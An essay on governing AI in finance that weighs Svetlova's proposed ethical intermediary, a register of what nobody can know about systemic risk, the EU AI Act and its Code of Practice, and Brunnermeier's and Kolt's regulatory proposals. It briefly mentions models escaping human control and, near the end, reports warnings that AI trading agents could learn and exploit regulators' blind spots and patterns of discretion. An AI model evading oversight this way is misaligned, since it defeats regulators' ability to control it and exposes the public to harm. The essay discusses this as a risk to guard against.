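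After a crash, firms, vendors and officials have strong reason to argue that somebody else should have known. Svetlova would prefer that they learn from it, as people in aerospace do. American pilots, for example, can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation authority normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. This protection gives pilots a reason to be honest. Finance would need something similar, because a list of unanswerable questions would not by itself persuade a fund manager to admit that her model went wrong.

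The remaining reason is that the description would show where people and algorithms are likely to fail. Brunnermeier gives the example of a trading system trained on data from decades of falling interest rates. It may learn to hold long-term bonds, which made money throughout that period, and keep holding them when rates rise. White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that some such surprises will always remain, so people who deploy AI need measures in place to contain the harm. They expect regulation that takes ignorance into account to fail less often, but their paper reviews existing research and does not test this.

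All four reasons also apply to questions that nobody can answer in time for a decision, even if someone might answer them in fifty years. A regulator who has to set duties this year needs to know what firms can find out this year. The case for describing the limits of knowledge therefore doesn't depend on proving that any question is unanswerable in principle.

### The ethical intermediary

Svetlova would give the task to the ethical intermediary, a body she proposes above the level of firms. She suggests that professional associations or the World Economic Forum's proposed "system-wide intelligence hubs" could play this role. The hubs would collect good practice and arbitrate during crashes. The intermediary would work out which relationships between people and programs contribute most to systemic risk, and gather and share knowledge about how AI systems interact. It would consult software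 engineers and citizens as well as traders and firms. It would also act on behalf of people like the Spanish farmer, who cannot question a firm he has never heard of.

Svetlova does not think regulators can do all this, because the law has to address individual firms. Official inquiries have also come after crashes and have focused more on the speed of trading than on programs that find their own strategies. But since 2008 many countries have set up authorities to watch over the financial system as a whole, which could monitor AI continuously if lawmakers told them to. Her criticism shows that somebody should do the work, though perhaps not that it requires a new body.

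The intermediary would begin with a landscape assessment, which Svetlova takes from Charlotte Stix's 2021 paper *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. People carry out this survey before drawing up principles for AI, and it covers what the technology can do, what might speed up or slow down its spread, what the public and policymakers understand and worry about, and which laws already apply. Stix compares it to the impact assessments governments make before introducing a regulation, and hopes it will reveal blind spots and practical difficulties early. Svetlova adds a description of what nobody can find out. This changes the purpose somewhat, since Stix wants people to find their blind spots so they can deal with them, while some of the gaps Svetlova describes would remain.

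Svetlova proposes moving the duty to know from firms to the intermediary because firms see too little of the market to estimate their own contribution to systemic risk. Yet she also asks the intermediary to investigate what nobody can know, and gives a firm's contribution to systemic risk as a possible example. If the intermediary can estimate that contribution, it is not an area where knowledge is impossible. Otherwise, the intermediary is excused by the same principle as the firm, and moving the duty achieves nothing for this question.

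She could resolve the tension by always stating who cannot answer a question. A single fund cannot know how many other funds will sell at the same level of volatility, but an intermediary that collects the funds' selling thresholds can count how many will. Neither the fund nor the intermediary can know how human traders would react to a crash unlike any before it. The duty to know passes to the intermediary in the first case and lapses in the second, although the fund and the intermediary may both still have a duty to find out as much as they can.

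The answer also depends on the intermediary's powers. A professional association can ask its members for their thresholds but cannot make them reply, and those with the most to hide may refuse. The number would then stay unknown only because lawmakers had left the question to a body without legal powers. Svetlova wants the intermediary to cooperate with regulators, who can demand data, but she points out that even regulators, with their better access, have struggled to learn how trading algorithms interact.

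### Two sample entries

Svetlova does not say what her description would look like. To be useful, each entry would need to include an exact question, who cannot answer it, why they cannot, what would overturn this judgment, and what people should do in the meantime. The table fills these in for two questions about the market in the example.

| | One fund's model | A shared provider |
|---|---|---|
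| **Question** | How many percentage points lower would the probability of a 20 per cent fall in share prices within a year be if this fund replaced its model with human traders tomorrow and other firms kept their models? | How many of the 50 largest funds use AI models from the same company to choose or place trades? |
| **Who cannot answer it** | The fund, its vendor, regulators and researchers, except with a range | Any single fund, and the public; a regulator could find out |
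| **Reason** | Nobody can observe the market with and without the model on the same day, crashes are rare, and nobody knows how people would react to a new kind of crash | Contracts are confidential, and some funds do not know which model runs inside the software they buy |
| **What would overturn the judgment** | A simulation that repeatedly predicts how traders behave in conditions it was not built on | Complete answers from the funds and their suppliers |
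| **Duty meanwhile** | The fund asks its vendor about other users, keeps every version of the model and limits its sales; the regulator limits how fast programs can sell | Funds find out which models they depend on; the regulator collects the answers and tests what would happen if the largest provider failed |

The entry on the fund's model means only that nobody who has to act on the answer can get it at present. Nobody has proved that the question is unanswerable in principle. The entry should also give whatever range the evidence supports, because a range may be enough to settle whether the fund should keep its model, and a manager who read only the word "unknown" would miss this.

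The question about the shared provider can be answered, because the funds and their suppliers together have the necessary information. Existing surveys come close to answering it. The British survey measured how much firms as a whole rely on the three largest suppliers of AI models, but not how many large funds would have to stop trading if one of the three failed.

The regulator would have to count the funds that depend on company A indirectly as well as those that have a contract with it. Suppose 18 of the 50 funds have a contract with company A, and nine others buy research software that runs on company A's model. If she asks the funds only about their contracts, she will count 18, and she will reach 27 only if she also asks the software vendors which models they use. Some of the nine funds may learn from her that they depend on company A.

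A central bank can prepare for the failure of an AI model before identifying every institution that relies on the model. Brunnermeier proposes a stress test in which a widely used model fails, attackers compromise it, or its maker suddenly withdraws it. The central bank would check whether banks and market infrastructures could keep their critical functions running by switching to a rival's model or an older one. Because institutions in many countries use the same few models, he thinks central banks should coordinate the test internationally.

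### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to assess what it calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The volatility model does only one thing, so its vendor has no such duty, but the maker of a large language model that funds use for research may have one.

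The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies either way. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must identify "the systemic risks stemming from the model" and develop scenarios for each. It then gathers background information, tests the model, and models and estimates each risk. If it judges the risks unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the analysis is meant to gauge how likely and severe each risk is.

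The Commission is mostly concerned with dangers other than a market crash. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, its examples include models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and models that escape human control. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that the Code obliges signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their model could create, which could in principle include financial instability.

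Since 2010, European law has had a separate definition of systemic risk for finance. The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. An analyst applying this definition starts from the financial system and asks what could disrupt it, while under the AI Act she starts from the most advanced models and asks what large-scale harm their capabilities could cause. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that defining systemic risk by the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research on finance, which has focused on interactions.

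If two hundred funds run the same small volatility model, they create a systemic risk in the financial sense but not under the AI Act, since the model is neither general-purpose nor advanced. Hacker and colleagues would close this gap by distinguishing four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

- one model fails that many organisations use;
- several similar models fail together;
- a model and an online platform reinforce each other's effects;
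- institutions such as police forces or banks build models into their decisions.

The two hundred funds belong to the first level because they all depend on one model. They would belong to the second if each fund had its own model but all the models were trained on similar data. An outage at company A is also a failure of one widely used model, but it too fits the Act's definition poorly, because an old, unremarkable model can go offline as easily as an advanced one. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* describes a similar gap in biology. ESM3, a model specialised in proteins, meets many of the criteria that the Act associates with systemic risk, but it is unclear whether it is general enough for the duties to apply.

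The duties assume that a provider can learn something useful about what its own model adds to a risk. This is plausible for weapons. Researchers can give the model to one group of volunteers and withhold it from another, then compare how far each gets with a harmless but similarly difficult task. The experiment can involve many people and, unlike a market crash, can be repeated. But the provider also needs to know what else is available, because withdrawing one model changes little if a rival's model gives the same help. The European Commission allows for this in the Code, which suggests that signatories study the capabilities of other models on the market.

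For a market collapse, the presupposition is much more doubtful. The provider of a language model may not know what funds do with it, and knows even less about the programs other funds run. The Code does not require an exact figure, and its signatories recognise the importance of precaution where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". The word "yet" suggests that the gap is temporary, but a provider that expects it to last must still decide whether the risk is acceptable. An entry like the one for the fund's model would help the provider explain what it could not estimate and what it did instead.

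One provision of the Code suits such cases. Signatories accept that information about a serious incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time they hear of it, so they need to track relevant information beforehand. A provider can do this even if nobody can estimate its model's contribution, and its records may later help someone narrow the range.

### Rules that need less knowledge

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) also criticises the Act's definition of systemic risk. The paper argues that this definition, which covers actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm, largely ignores the unpredictable way in which harm can cascade through connected systems. It calls for regulators to intervene early and on a large scale, keep adapting the rules, and act on less evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard when preliminary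 tests reveal a dangerous capability, without waiting for studies of exactly how likely and how large the harm is.

Kolt and colleagues argue for acting early because the harm from delay can grow faster than the cost of precaution. Suppose a faulty trading tool reaches twice as many firms each week. If the regulator waits five weeks for complete evidence, 2⁵ = 32 times as many firms will have the tool. If she imposes an extra safety check during those five weeks, it costs only five times as much as a one-week check. A delay can therefore do much more harm than an unnecessary precaution. The comparison would be different for a tool that ten firms use and nobody copies, and Kolt and colleagues accept that regulators must first judge whether a risk is likely to spread this fast. They leave setting actual thresholds to future work.

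A judgment that nobody can answer a question may go out of date, so each entry in a description of non-knowledge should have a deadline for review. Under a similar rule in the European Commission's Code, signatories reassess their safety procedures at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and sooner if a serious incident suggests that the procedures are inadequate.

Kolt and colleagues prefer open-ended standards, which leave officials some discretion, to detailed rules that try to cover every contingency. Brunnermeier agrees that detailed rules are dangerous but trusts discretion less. If AI agents come to understand the authorities better than the authorities understand them, they will find any pattern in how officials use their discretion and exploit it. He therefore recommends simple, strict rules that leave officials little room to depart from them.

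Value at risk illustrates the problem with finely tuned rules, because it does not measure how much a fund could lose on its worst days. A program that has to earn as much as possible within a value-at-risk limit may therefore collect positions that rarely lose money but lose an enormous amount when they do. A plain cap on a fund's borrowing is harder to evade in this way, but it also restricts funds that would have borrowed safely. Brunnermeier calls blunt rules a retreat and admits that they penalise good and bad risks alike.

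He supports the case for simplicity with a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who does not know everything a worker might do. Suppose the employer knows one method that produces output worth 100 and costs the worker 10 in effort. If she pays him 40 per cent of whatever he produces, this method leaves him with 40 − 10 = 30. He will switch to a method she has never heard of only if it leaves him with at least 30, so his pay must be at least 30, and his output at least

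30 / 0.4 = 75.

Whatever the unknown method is, the employer keeps 60 per cent, which comes to at least 45. Carroll proved that, under his assumptions, a contract of this form gives her the best possible guarantee. The result shows that someone can secure a minimum outcome without knowing all of the other side's options. It does not identify which market rules a regulator should adopt, because a regulator does not pay trading programs a wage.

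Regulators can partly combine the advice of Kolt and colleagues with Brunnermeier's by applying a simple rule strictly and revising it at fixed intervals. The entry on the fund's model would help them choose the rule. Officials could not calculate a tax on each fund in proportion to its contribution to systemic risk, though it sounds fair, because nobody has the number it requires. They can limit how fast every program sells without that number.

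Brunnermeier also proposes dividing the market into a slow venue for simple orders and a fast one in which AI programs dominate. If trading breaks down in the fast venue, people can still trade in the slow one. The drawback is that buyers and sellers have fewer trading partners in normal times. The division would also make it safer to switch the programs off in an emergency, because essential trading could move to the slow venue. In a single market, switching them off could interrupt trades that protect funds against losses and remove most of the willing buyers. A regulator might also learn something by comparing the venues, although they would attract different traders and so differ in more than their use of AI.

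These proposals are preparations for an extreme scenario, and Brunnermeier expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the dangers. A borrowing cap would be useful even if that scenario never happened. A divided market is harder to justify in advance, because traders would bear its cost every day.

### Objections to declaring a limit

People have wrongly declared limits to knowledge before. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever be able to study the chemical composition of the stars because, he reasoned, chemists need something to analyse and people can only look at stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element emits and absorbs light of particular colours, and astronomers began to identify elements in the stars from their light. Two decades before Comte wrote, Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped the dark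 lines in sunlight that made this possible, but nobody understood them yet.

Comte's mistake was to infer from the lack of a method that no method was possible. Limits backed by a proof have held up better. In 1837, two years after Comte's claim, Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure with a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts, and no later discovery will change this. Nobody has proved that a fund's contribution to systemic risk is unknowable, so the entry should claim less than Comte did. It should also state what would overturn it. Comte could have named "a way to analyse a substance without a sample", which would have told chemists what to look for.

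A declared limit may also discourage research. If the size of a fund model's contribution is on an official list of things nobody can know, few research councils will pay for another attempt to determine it. Wantzel's proof saved people from wasting their time, but discouraging research here could be a serious loss. White and Lidskog think research, including research into how AI systems fail, will very likely remove much of the present ignorance about AI. They also name some limits that will remain. Nobody can find out everything about how a system will behave before people use it, new knowledge brings awareness of new gaps, and some surprises are impossible to anticipate. These limits imply that some things will stay unknown, but not which ones, so they do not justify giving up on any particular question.

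The intermediary could reduce this danger by treating every question as open unless somebody gives a good argument that it is unanswerable. It should demand stronger arguments from firms that would profit from the ignorance. Researchers could then use the column on what would overturn a judgment as a list of things to try.

It is harder to find somebody neutral to decide what cannot be known. A professional association depends on its members' fees, and its members benefit if their contributions count as unknowable. A regulator who failed to prevent a crash might welcome the same verdict. Academics face such pressures too. According to White and Lidskog, those who tolerate industry interference may have their expertise used for the industry's ends, while those who resist may be excluded from the discussion. They mention the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Union's expert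 group on AI, who complained in 2019 that industry had tried to sideline and dilute the objections of academic members.

Honest experts may disagree as well. Hacker and colleagues discuss Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario's argument that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can identify systemic risks in legitimate but incompatible ways, and that neither regulators nor online platforms have a principled way to make them converge. One expert might then consider a question unanswerable that another thinks she has already answered.

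If opponents can check the description, its author need not be neutral. A fund that wants its contribution listed as unknowable could be required to open its data to a researcher who would gain professionally from proving the fund wrong. If she fails, that is better evidence that the contribution is unknowable than a committee's assurance, though it is not proof. When experts still disagree, the entry can record both views, which fits Svetlova's wish that the intermediary preserve a diversity of opinions.

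Duties are different, because a fund cannot both slow its sales and not slow them. How much risk the public should bear while a question stays open is partly a political choice, and elected lawmakers have a better claim to make it than the experts who describe the limits. Svetlova would also have the intermediary define obligations to know, but she means moral obligations, which a legislature would have to adopt as law before it could enforce them.

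Brunnermeier warns that trading programs may learn which variables the authorities leave out of their models, and publishing the description of what regulators cannot see would make this easier. Regulators could publish the questions and duties but keep the details of their blind spots secret, though the farmer would then have less information if he wanted to ask why nobody had protected him. Brunnermeier thinks that AI will eventually decipher any deliberate vagueness, and that only genuine randomness within announced limits will remain unpredictable. For example, a regulator could announce how many funds she will inspect each month and choose them by lot.
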